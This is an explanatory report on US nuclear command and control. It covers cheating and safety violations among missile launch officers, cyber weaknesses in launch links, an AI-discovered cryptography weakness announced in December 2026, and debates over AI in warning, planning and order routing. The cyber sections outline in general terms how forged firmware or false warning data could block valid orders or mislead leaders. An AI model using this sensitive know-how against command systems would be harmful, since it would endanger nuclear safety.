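In March 2013, inspectors examined 22 areas at the Minot missile wing, which operated 150 missiles. They rated 21 of them satisfactory or better, according to the US Air Force's *Missile officer recertification program makes great strides*. Inspectors used a simulator and written questions to test the remaining area, crews' knowledge of launch operations, and rated it "marginal". The wing's commander compared that rating to a D grade. The Air Force publicly called the inspection a success.

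*Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers* (Burns, 2013), an Associated Press story, reported that in April the wing took 17 of its roughly 150 launch officers off duty for retraining. The Air Force later gave the number as 19. Lieutenant Colonel Jay Folds told the crews in an email that there was "such rot in the crew force" that officers tolerated safety violations to avoid inconvenience. Another officer faced possible discipline for deliberately breaking a rule in a way that could have exposed launch codes, though officials said there was no security breach.

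Folds told the crews to "crush any rules violators" and also to stop questioning their superiors' orders, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. These demands conflict when a superior breaks the rules, as a case at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana soon showed.

### Open blast doors

In April 2013, an officer at Minot left the blast door open to collect food from the cook while his partner slept. Safety rules forbid leaving the door open when one officer is asleep. In May, a crew at Malmstrom let in a maintenance team while one officer was asleep, according to Fox 13's *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept* (2013). The Malmstrom officer who had been asleep at first lied about the door, but KSL reported that she later confessed and said her crew commander had encouraged the lie. The two-person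 rule depends on each officer being willing to report the other's violations, and by her account both had covered this one up.

An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that crews stood more than 16,000 day-long alerts a year and that these were the only two such cases. But one of the Minot officers admitted to earlier violations, and officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, that crews had broken the rule many more times without being caught.

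An intruder would still have had to get past armed patrols, cameras and the guarded building above the elevator. Blair worried that the Pentagon might have to cancel the codes if an intruder might have seen them. He thought this could leave the president unable to launch strategic forces until the Pentagon issued new ones. An open door could therefore prevent an authorized launch as well as raise the risk of an unauthorized one.

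### The force's commander and a perfect score

Malmstrom's missile wing failed a nuclear safety inspection in August 2013 because of errors in a security exercise. Its commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, soon fired the head of his security forces, according to the Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014).

In October the Air Force dismissed Major General Michael Carey, who oversaw all 450 land-based missiles. Its inspector general had concluded that he drank too much and behaved inappropriately on an official trip to Moscow. Carey had told the Associated Press that missile officers at Minot were "not unhappy", but people on the trip heard him say that his force had the worst morale in the Air Force and that his superiors weren't supporting him.

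Inspectors returned to Malmstrom later that month, and Stanley announced that his people were leaving with "a perfect score", although some of his launch officers were sharing test answers at the time.

### Test answers by text message

The Air Force found the cheating by accident. Drug investigators examining the phones of two officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California found messages that led them to other officers, including some at Malmstrom. On the phones of launch officers there, they found answers to the monthly proficiency tests. The cheating was announced publicly on January 15, 2014, according to *A year later* by Lowther (2015), who served on the team that later investigated the missile force.

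The number of officers under investigation grew from 34 that day to 92 on January 30 and 100 by March 27. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), a team under Lieutenant General James Holmes reviewed 88 of the 100 cases, confirmed 79 and cleared nine officers. The other 12 cases fell outside its review, most of them because criminal investigators still had them. Malmstrom had about 200 launch officers, so roughly half came under investigation.

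| What the 79 officers did | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Received test information | 30 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |

The breakdown comes from Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*. The exchange centered on four officers and went back to November 2011. One message included a photograph of a classified answer.

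The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom: the commander of the operations group and his deputy, four squadron commanders, two directors of operations, and the officer in charge of evaluation standards. Stanley resigned. None of the ten had taken part in the cheating, but the Air Force held them responsible for failing to notice it.

### Why 90 percent was not enough

Launch officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions, on launch codes, missile operations and how to handle war orders. The pass mark was 90 percent. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles, said that none of the officers had needed help to pass. They cheated to get perfect scores because commanders used the scores to decide promotions, sometimes as the only factor separating candidates.

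An officer with a 98 percent chance of answering each question correctly passes a 30-question test 99.7 percent of the time but gets a perfect score only 55 percent of the time. The chance of three perfect scores in a month is about one in six. Even an officer with a 99.9 percent chance on each question has only about a one in three chance of getting perfect scores all year. If a career depends on perfect scores, even very good officers have a reason to cheat, and those who refuse to cheat look worse than those who cheat.

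Some superiors also encouraged or tolerated the cheating. According to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, instructors at the training base in California led students to expect help on tests at their first posting. One crew member called squadron leaders "just another generation of cheaters", and 60.2 percent of respondents to a survey for the Holmes investigation agreed that those leaders knew of improper behavior.

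Wilson instead stressed the role of the four officers and suggested that the scandal would probably never have happened without them. He said investigators had asked every crew member at the other two missile bases about cheating and had found none. But they had not searched phones there, and the cheating at Malmstrom had first been discovered through phones rather than questioning. The survey also suggests that the problem predated the four officers. Cheating at the other bases seems likely but has not been proved.

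### How punishment hides errors

The pressure for perfection went beyond tests. Welch and a retired admiral, John Harvey, led an independent review of the nuclear forces for the Department of Defense and submitted it to the defense secretary in June 2014. They concluded that "micro-perfection generates macro-risk to the mission." They found that leaders treated trivial mistakes like major failures, and that one person's bad day could cause a whole wing to fail an inspection.

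The incentive is easy to write down. Let *R* be the penalty for an error that an officer reports, *H* the penalty for an error that he hides and someone later discovers, and *d* the chance of discovery. An officer who thinks only of his career will report the error if

R < dH.

If one in twenty hidden errors is discovered (*d* = 0.05), reporting an error lowers a crew member's expected penalty only when the penalty for reporting it (*R*) is less than a twentieth of the penalty for being caught hiding it (*H*). When a force punishes every error equally, *R* equals *H*, and reporting never lowers the expected penalty. More inspections raise *d*, but they don't help if commanders also punish reported errors more harshly.

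That may be what happened after 2007. The 2014 reviewers counted 32 inspections and similar exercises at Minot's missile wing in 2013, taking up more than 100 days. They concluded that this "inspection culture" had grown since the bomber incident and left units less time to become good at their jobs. Kristensen writes in *Defense Science Board* that Welch's own panel had already recommended fewer inspections a few years after that incident.

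Even experienced outsiders could miss the problem. Welch's panel rated the nuclear force "thoroughly professional" in 2013, according to PBS, while officers at Malmstrom were sharing test answers.

### Whether the weapons stayed secure

The Air Force gave much the same reply each time, that the weapons had remained safe and secure. After the Minot inspection, General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, went further and argued that the Air Force's aggressive response showed the integrity of the system (Miles 2013, *Stratcom Chief*).

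The evidence supports the Air Force's narrow claim that no one could have set off a weapon. Raaberg found that the B-52's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles in 2007, and Strategic Command confirmed that the codes remained secret. In 2013, missile crews still needed an unlock code from outside the launch center, and cheating or leaving a door open did not give them one. No public evidence suggests that an intruder reached a launch center.

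The claim that the weapons were never unsecured in 2007 is much weaker. From when the tow crew collected the missiles on August 29 until the discovery at Barksdale the next day, nobody knew that they needed to be protected as nuclear weapons. The bomber's crew could also have dropped them in an emergency without knowing they were nuclear.

The Air Force was probably right that most launch officers knew their jobs. When Strategic Command ordered the whole missile force to retake the test, 95.6 percent of 472 officers passed, in line with earlier results, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. This supports Wilson's view that officers had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass. Still, about 21 officers failed, and their job allows very little room for error.

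The second-person safeguard suffered most. If each of the 79 officers had independently had even a 5 percent chance of reporting the cheating, the chance that none would report it would have been less than 2 percent. None did, which suggests they shared a belief that officers did not report one another. Many might still have stopped a partner who tried to launch a missile without an order, since sharing test answers is a far smaller offense. But the lie about the blast door shows that officers also concealed a violation of at least one weapons safety rule.

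Kehler's argument holds for the Minot inspection, in which the Air Force found the weakness itself, but not for Malmstrom, where neither commanders nor inspectors discovered two years of cheating.

### Reforms and later checks

In March 2014, the Air Force made the monthly tests pass-fail and stopped recording scores. Wilson also planned to evaluate launch officers more like aircrews, on a 17-month cycle that included observing them in the field. The Air Force set aside $19 million that year for improvements such as refurbishing launch centers, and requested $455 million for the next to sustain the missile squadrons, their helicopters and communications. It also simplified the Personnel Reliability Program.

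A separate internal review remains classified, but the Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) describes three patterns. People had stopped reporting old problems that nobody fixed. Some fixes had made problems worse. Other problems were common knowledge in the field, but nobody had told the leadership.

The Defense Department was slow to carry out the reviews' recommendations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked 247 actions that came out of the 2014 reviews, and 91 were still open in March 2020. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (GAO, 2021) reported that 82 remained open the following year. GAO also found that the department was measuring progress for its security forces partly with morale surveys that had missing data, entry errors and low response rates. In October 2022, the department told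 its branches to reassess such measures every year, which GAO accepted as meeting its recommendation.

Drug cases continued after the reforms, so closing a recommendation does not prove that behavior has changed. The 2013 investigation had found that one launch officer at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming received drug-related messages. In May 2018, the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen at the same base over an LSD ring, which investigators uncovered in 2016 through an airman's slip on social media. Courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing the drug. The airmen belonged to the force that guarded the missiles, not to the launch crews, and the Air Force said that none had used drugs on duty. Under its rules, using hallucinogens is grounds for permanent removal from nuclear work because the drugs can cause flashbacks.

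In November 2024, the Air Force removed Colonel Jeremy Russell, commander of the maintenance group at Malmstrom, after an investigation. A base spokesman would not tell Task & Purpose what the investigation found, so the removal could mean that problems had returned or that the Air Force was dealing with them earlier.

### Signs of decay

Inspectors can recognize this kind of decay by comparing official records with what people actually do.

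| Sign | Example | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An informal document runs the work | The slides at Minot in 2007 | The signed schedule and the papers that crews carry |
| Steps shrink or overlap | A sheet of paper in place of placards and cones | The time a check should take and the time it takes |
| Almost every score is perfect | The tests at Malmstrom | Usual scores and scores on a test nobody has seen |
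| Leaders and crews describe different units | The survey on improper behavior | Commanders' accounts and anonymous answers |
| Staffing looks full but experience is thin | Units with every post filled but too few qualified people | Posts filled and people qualified to do the work |

Perfect scores are the easiest warning sign to misread because they look like success. If 95 percent of the scores on a 30-question test are perfect, the officers must either be answering about 99.8 percent of questions correctly or be getting help, and a new test would show which.

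An inspector should also ask how each known violation came to light. A routine check found the warheads at Barksdale, and a drug investigation exposed the cheating at Malmstrom. A unit whose own members report small mistakes is probably healthier than one whose record looks clean until outsiders find violations.

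## Cyber weaknesses in launch links and authentication

A crew that follows every rule still depends on cables, radios and computers that it can't inspect. These can break, or someone else can take control of them. Authentication codes protect well against forged launch orders, but an attacker can do harm in other ways.

### What an intruder could cause

| What an intruder causes | Main safeguard | What the safeguard does not cover |
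|---|---|---|
| Crews receive a false order | Sealed authenticators, unlock codes and a second officer | Someone in a command center who has the real codes |
| Crews don't receive a valid order | Other routes, such as radio from an aircraft | A fault or attack that cuts every route |
| Leaders see an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real one | A second kind of sensor, and officers who doubt the data | Sensors that send their data through the same network |
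| Leaders or crews stop trusting the system | Tests, inspections and repairs | Doubts that nobody can settle during a crisis |

Authentication codes protect only against forged orders. They can make a genuine order more likely to be blocked, because a crew must reject it if its code arrives garbled.

Authentication codes don't protect against a false warning, because a president who believes it gives a genuine order. Engineers can attach codes to warning data, but a matching code proves only which radar or satellite sent the data, not that an attack is under way. A defective chip caused the false alarm that nearly led Brzezinski to wake Carter. An intruder could cause the same alarm on purpose, and the officers watching the screens would have as little time to discover that it was false.

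The Nuclear Threat Initiative has warned that commanders could face false warnings or lose trust in their ability to control their own forces. Losing that trust could be dangerous even if every weapon still worked, because a president who suspects that the launch links are failing has a reason to order a launch while he still can. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay described the opposite danger in "Thermonuclear cyberwar" (2017), which Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons* cites. A government that has secretly disabled part of an enemy's nuclear force can't reveal this without giving the enemy a chance to repair the damage. The enemy therefore remains confident in weapons that no longer work, and neither side backs down.

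### Fifty missiles out of contact

The best-documented failure of American launch links was accidental. Early on October 23, 2010, the five launch centers of a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with all 50 of their Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the land-based force. VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong* quotes a lieutenant telling a support center by phone at nearly 2 a.m., "we… have no idea what's happening right now."

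The launch centers take turns sending electronic queries to the missiles to check their condition. Air Force spokesman Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas said one center had apparently transmitted in the wrong time slot (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*). Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. Early reports of a power failure, which Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) repeated, were wrong.

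Investigators traced the fault to a replacement circuit card that was an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated in its slot. *Eighth of an inch error* (Burns, 2013) reported that the same problem had occurred in 1998 and that the Air Force had never implemented some of the recommendations from that incident. One was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing any of them, which the investigators thought might have prevented the 2010 failure.

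Crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. They switched all 50 missiles to one launch center, which normally controls ten, and most of the other centers soon rejoined the network. In the meantime the crews could not rely on the status data, so security forces spent several hours checking every silo.

Blair's *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, says that during the outage the crews could neither have fired the missiles if the president had ordered it nor have told whether an enemy was trying to launch them. Air Force officials insisted that they had never lost the ability to launch, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*, and Thomas added that there was never any danger of an unauthorized launch.

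The two accounts of whether the missiles could be launched are compatible if the officials were counting the backup, an airborne command post that could take over from the crews. But the backup would have needed an aircraft in the air, and even then it may not have been available immediately. The War Zone reported in 2020 that missiles start checking for an aircraft's commands only after crews leave a six-hourly prompt unanswered for ten minutes. If the same timing applied in 2010 and the outage began at a random point between prompts, a given missile had only about a one in ten chance of starting to check before the 45 minutes were up.

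Thomas was probably right about unauthorized launches, because a launch still required an unlock code that the crews did not have. But the outage weakened another safeguard, because crews without contact could not reliably inhibit a wrongful launch command from another center. Moving control of all 50 missiles to one center also left no other center to monitor it until the rest rejoined.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that John Noonan, a former missile officer at the same base, called the failure "a big deal". In 300 day-long alerts, he had seen a single missile lose contact three or four times. If such rare failures were independent, 50 missiles would almost never lose contact at once. These 50 did because the centers shared a communications system that one badly fitted card could jam.

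### A naval transmitter and a second source

The Air Force found no sign of tampering in 2010, but Blair reports that a wider search ordered by Barack Obama found a weakness that could have let outsiders disable Minuteman missiles for days or weeks. Disabling them would have blocked a launch order rather than created a false one.

Blair also describes an older risk of a false launch order. In the mid-1990s, the Pentagon discovered that outsiders might have been able to take control of a naval radio transmitter used to send launch orders to missile submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected launch order without confirming it through a second source.

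Blair based this account on interviews with military officials, and no public document seems to confirm it. The Chatham House report cites his article, so it does not independently support all of his account. Still, the account is plausible and fits his statement elsewhere that a submarine crew would surface to confirm an order if the alert level had not risen beforehand.

The Navy's remedy doesn't depend on finding every flaw in the equipment, because an intruder would have to deceive the crew through two separate routes. In peacetime, the rule only slightly weakens the assurance that a genuine order will "always" be carried out, since a genuine order without warning is very unlikely. But it would give less protection in a crisis, when crews expect an order.

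### What reviewers found, and what the Pentagon has fixed

In 2013, the Defense Science Board concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical military computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. It recommended that Strategic Command make sure nuclear forces and their communications could survive such an attack. The board's conclusion covered the military as a whole, and it did not report that anyone had broken into the nuclear command system.

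The Government Accountability Office had more direct evidence, though it was not limited to nuclear weapons. The office reported in 2018 that testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they examined during development between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. Some program officials dismissed such results as unrealistic. The auditors did not identify the weapons, so the report does not show how nuclear systems performed.

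In 2018, Chatham House, a British research institute, judged attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons to be relatively likely and warned that design errors, human mistakes or suppliers could introduce weaknesses. Its analysis relied on public information and expert discussion rather than tests, so it is more useful for identifying possible weaknesses than for judging how exposed any one country is.

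A law passed in 2017 requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control every year. Strategic Command's head also became responsible for overseeing NC3 as a whole, and the Pentagon's 2024 surety standards cover unauthorized digital access. Outsiders can see these new rules and reviews, but they can't easily tell whether particular weaknesses are gone or whether the equipment resists attack, because the government, for good reason, keeps test results secret.

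*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, finds that responsibility for modernizing NC3 is still divided among too many organizations. This division affects security because a weakness can lie between two systems that each pass their own tests.

### Old equipment and new networks

Until 2019, part of the system that sent messages to American nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks and a computer from the 1970s. The Air Force then replaced the disks with modern digital storage. Officers who ran the system saw its age as an advantage because it had no internet address, so a distant intruder had no obvious way to reach it. Other people often cited the disks as proof of neglect.

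General Kehler made a similar argument to the Senate in 2013. He said that many of the old links were point-to-point wired connections, which made them hard for outsiders to attack. Some experts quoted by VICE News asked why the government would spend billions to replace a relatively safe system with one that might be more vulnerable.

Isolating a system from other networks does not fully protect it, because technicians still bring in spare parts and update software. A supplier's mistake or a dishonest employee can compromise it through either route. The links at F.E. Warren ran through buried cables, but a replacement part still jammed them. Old equipment also becomes harder to repair as manufacturers stop making parts and the people who understand it retire. It may be unable to record intrusions, so a lack of reported intrusions could mean that nobody was able to detect them.

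An example with invented numbers shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose an isolated system has five ways in, each with a 1 percent chance of letting an intruder through in a given year. A networked system has 200 ways in, but they are better defended, so the chance for each is only 0.1 percent. The yearly chance of a break-in is about 5 percent for the isolated system and about 18 percent for the networked one.

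If defenders take two years to notice an intruder in the isolated system but only a week in the networked one, the isolated system would have an intruder inside for about 36 days a year on average, and the networked system for about a day and a half. The isolated system is still better against someone who needs only a few minutes of access and can choose when to act, for instance to create a false warning, while the networked system is better against someone who wants to block an order and so must stay hidden until a war starts.

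The result depends on how quickly defenders notice and remove an intruder, so a poorly monitored network has the disadvantages of both. Software updates on nuclear systems also need long testing, because a faulty update could block a valid order. A flaw that an internet company fixes in a day could therefore remain in a launch system for months.

Cortino and Murphy describe U.S. nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a patchwork that grew over decades and last received a significant upgrade in the 1980s. After the Cold War, attention shifted to terrorism and the Pentagon put off replacing much of the system. The new communications rely more on internet-like networks and digital services, which may not have been tested in every condition a nuclear war could create. These networks can send a message around damage that would cut a single cable, but the Pentagon would have to decide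 how much of the routing to leave to AI.

Hays expects digital equipment to be faster and more resilient than the old analog equipment, but also to have weaknesses that the analog equipment did not. He calls for security throughout the supply chain and across every link, including satellites. This seems right, because replacing an old component with a secure one achieves little if an intruder can reach the replacement through a neighboring system.

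The largest such change for missile crews will be the Sentinel, which is due to replace the Minuteman. The program includes new launch centers and fiber-optic cables. In 2024, the Pentagon estimated its cost at about $141 billion, 81 percent more than planned, and attributed most of the increase to the ground facilities and launch equipment. The Air Force has to keep the old system secure while it builds the new one. Engineers have a rare chance to design protection in from the start, but their choices may have to last for decades.

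### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

Those choices became harder on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, another AI company. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

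The announcement followed a confusing week, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). On Monday, Anthropic had disclosed a different result, a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to the new standards faster, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately.

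The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cleared up part of the confusion. He said the discovery behind the NSA's warning was new, valid and unrelated to Monday's result (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The discovery concerned algorithms already in use.

There were earlier signs that AI could do such work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the December weaknesses do.

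Nobody has publicly linked the December weaknesses to nuclear systems. The NSA's advice applies to national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used to command military forces, so in principle it covers nuclear command. But the NSA also designs secret algorithms for the government, and the public does not know which algorithms protect launch orders.

The weaknesses are unlikely to help anyone forge a sealed authenticator. Its characters are random, so a forger could not calculate them, even with an AI model, and would have to guess.

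A digital signature is more exposed. The signer has a secret number, the private key, and publishes a related number, the public key. Software uses the private key to sign a particular message or file, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The method is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Anyone who found a mathematical shortcut for doing so could forge a signature on any message or file, and it would pass the check.

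The December weaknesses are probably in public-key methods like these, because the post-quantum standards replace such methods. If so, the encryption of an Emergency Action Message may be less exposed, as long as it uses a secret key that both ends already share. Even an intruder who could read or alter the message would lack the code on the crew's unopened card.

The greater danger may be in the equipment that handles the order. Computers often check a signature before they accept new software, including firmware, the basic software built into a device. If a forger could sign false firmware, a device might install it as genuine. Depending on the device, the intruder could then block an order or show operators false information without forging a launch code. The NSA warned that firmware checks may be difficult or impossible to update once equipment is in service, and that operators may have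 to replace the hardware. It advised buyers to require the new standards from the start.

An enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later if the encryption fails. An expired launch code would be useless by then, but an old war plan might still be revealing. In October, the NSA described a separate danger to authentication, which it called "trust now, exploit later", in which equipment that relies on today's signatures could accept a forged one in the future. Launch systems designed to serve for decades are especially exposed to this danger.

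Under a policy that the NSA restated in October, new commercial products for national security systems must support the new methods from 2027, and by 2030 agencies are to phase out older products that don't support them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Nuclear forces also have a reason to move quickly, but they can't copy that schedule because they must test every replacement against both halves of the always/never rule.

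The announcement may also affect confidence before anyone exploits the weaknesses. Caputo and colleagues report that cryptocurrency prices plunged as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. Military commanders have secret details that investors lack, but an ally or an enemy may not know whether American links are still sound. Faster replacement would help reassure them, but many more technicians would be fitting new parts into old equipment, the kind of work that caused 50 missiles to drop out of contact in 2010.

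## Deciding which steps software may take over

As the Pentagon replaces its old launch equipment, it must decide which steps people will still perform. Software has long handled some steps, such as checking the code that unlocks a weapon, but no government admits to letting a machine decide whether to use one.

Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command, but their accounts are mostly consistent if AI is arriving in supporting tools rather than in the launch procedure itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews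 Are Critical* described the integration as under way. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work, though some continue, such as AI for the cyber defense of nuclear command, control and communications. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cites job listings for AI engineers at Strategic Command, but these show what contractors want to build, not what crews use.

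### Judging the warning and preparing options

American warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and people judge whether the threat is real. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help them make that judgment. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor from its odd readings. The last kind of tool might have caught the defective chip behind the false alarm that reached Brzezinski.

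Human doubt has also stopped false alarms. On September 26, 1983, a partly automated Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly suspected a computer error and did not pass the warning on. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who ask for a human in the loop have someone like Petrov in mind.

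The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on context that the sensors do not measure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and the warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. An alarm then has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. Software that made false alarms ten times rarer would raise this to 9 percent, so officers should still doubt the alarm, even though they might never have seen a false one. But if a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, an alarm from the older system would have a 91 percent chance of being real. The political situation matters more here than the better software, and Agahi warns that AI may lack that context.

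Processing warning data faster would give leaders only a little more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* argues that AI could extend this time by handling large volumes of satellite and radar data. American warning crews have three minutes for their first judgment, so even instant software could save no more than that. It could not make ground radars detect a missile sooner. A president may have only six minutes to decide, however, so saving three would still be valuable.

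Preparing options takes much longer, so automation could save more time there. General Anthony Cotton, who headed Strategic Command in 2024, said that if a president asked for something new, he would rather answer in "a couple of minutes" than a couple of hours, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). A president might then get a smaller strike better suited to the situation instead of choosing from plans prepared in advance. But the hours of planning also give lawyers time to review the strike and advisers time to object. They would lose that time if commanders treated a plan as approved once it was finished.

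In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) proposes using AI to estimate how an enemy would respond to each option. In his hypothetical example, a model forecasts the response to a conventional American strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. It gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 percent of no response, 10 percent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 percent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among others. Peters argues reasonably that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

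It would be very hard to find out whether an estimated 2 percent risk of a strike on Hawaii is accurate. Even if twenty similar crises had passed without a strike, the true risk in each could still be 10 percent, because at that risk twenty crises in a row would pass without a strike about 12 percent of the time. The New Republic reports that a system made by Rhombus, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That record is some evidence of how well the system predicts common events, but very little evidence of how well it would predict nuclear use.

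### Sending the order and carrying it out

Officials have said little in public about automating the next step, in which officers turn the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message. Software could fill in the plan and codes and catch typing errors, but it would save a minute or two at most. This step is also the duty officers' last chance to question the order before crews receive it. If software drafted the message and an officer still had to send it, the officers would keep most of that chance.

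Routing the message is a better candidate for automation. In 2025, Major General Ty Neuman, the director of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, proposed that AI choose the "fastest and most secure pathway" from the president to the crews. He expected signals to go "in 100 different directions", some of them compromised, and said a human operator could not tell which route was safe.

The delay from having a person choose the radio link has almost no benefit, because the operator is not judging whether the order is wise. Automating the choice would also save little time in peacetime, since crews already receive messages within seconds. It would matter most in a war, when links were failing faster than people could track them.

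Software could also make delivery less reliable by narrowing the choice to one route. Suppose three independent links each have a 90 percent chance of delivering the message. Sending it over all three fails once in 1,000 times. Software that picks a single link, and picks one that works 99 percent of the time, fails ten times as often. Using software to add routes would therefore be safer than using it to choose among them, unless sending over a compromised link would do serious harm, for instance by alerting the enemy.

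An intruder who controlled the routing software could block an order, but the sealed authenticator would keep him from forging one. Neuman acknowledged that if the data were corrupted, nobody could tell whether the AI's output was right, so he wanted a human in the loop. That safeguard is hard to reconcile with his claim that a human operator can't judge the routes.

The remaining steps offer less to gain:

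- **Checking codes.** Software would make fewer slips than a tired crew, but the crew needs only seconds, and the software would give an intruder something to attack.
- **Unlocking.** The restraint comes from the people who decide whether to send the code, so software that stored the codes and released them by itself would remove that restraint.
- **Turning the keys.** Automation would save a minute or two and would work even if crews were dead or refused, with the same drawback as the Russian General Staff's power to bypass its crews.

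Some strategists would also automate the decision to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, quote a 2019 proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin for an American "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The strongest argument for such a system is that new weapons leave so little warning that an attack could destroy the command system before anyone ordered a response. But advance instructions and submarines at sea already address that danger, and even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system was, by most accounts, not fully automatic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates automated retaliatory launch as highly risky and advises against it.

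### What governments have promised

Most nuclear-armed governments have now promised some form of human control. Some promises cover only the decision to use a weapon, while others also cover the information on which that decision is based. The Arms Control Association has collected the main statements.

| Statement | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The final decision |
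| Pakistan, to the United Nations | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decisions on use |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Perhaps also decisions short of use, such as raising the alert |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | The weapons, and people's "ultimate responsibility" for them |
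| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Political control, "regardless of any use of AI" |
| US Congress, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out an order, the weapons themselves and the validation of messages |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Potentially every step from warning to launch |
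| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Both sides of the decision, but without the words "all actions critical to" |

France repeated the 2022 commitment in its own report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan has also endorsed a 2024 summit document with nearly the same broad wording, so its position may go further than its statement to the United Nations. In 2026, Russia promised a decisive human role but did not specify any steps.

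The change in the American wording may be significant. In 2022, the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing the president, and in its 2026 report it promised one "in all cases" for informing him. A warning system run almost entirely by software, with one officer to pass on its conclusion, would arguably satisfy the later wording but not the earlier one. However, the Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming the existing policy, so the Trump administration may only have shortened the sentence.

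Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 is the only one of these statements that a legislature has enacted. However, its official title, as listed in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a provision that expresses a view without imposing a duty. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* summarizes the section as a directive that nuclear weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", but the passage it quotes provides only that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards".

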